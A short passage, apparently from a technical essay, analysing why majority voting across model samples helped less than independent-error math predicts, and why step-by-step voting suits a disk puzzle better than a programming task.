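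Voting should have helped far more if the errors had been independent. At 90% accuracy per turn, the majority of five independent answers would be right 99.1% of the time, and the 50% horizon would rise from 7 turns to 81. So the samples must have shared many errors. One likely reason is that they all read the same history, including the same earlier mistakes. Another is that the model had to answer immediately, so a sum too hard for one sample was too hard for all of them. In the puzzle, by contrast, each call had a fresh prompt and room to write before answering.

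This method would be harder to use for the invoicing task. The puzzle has one correct move at each step, and the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. A programming task isn't already divided into steps, two good edits seldom match word for word, and the files alone may not show why a line is there. If no call at step 40 included information about the failing test, most of them might vote to delete the check.
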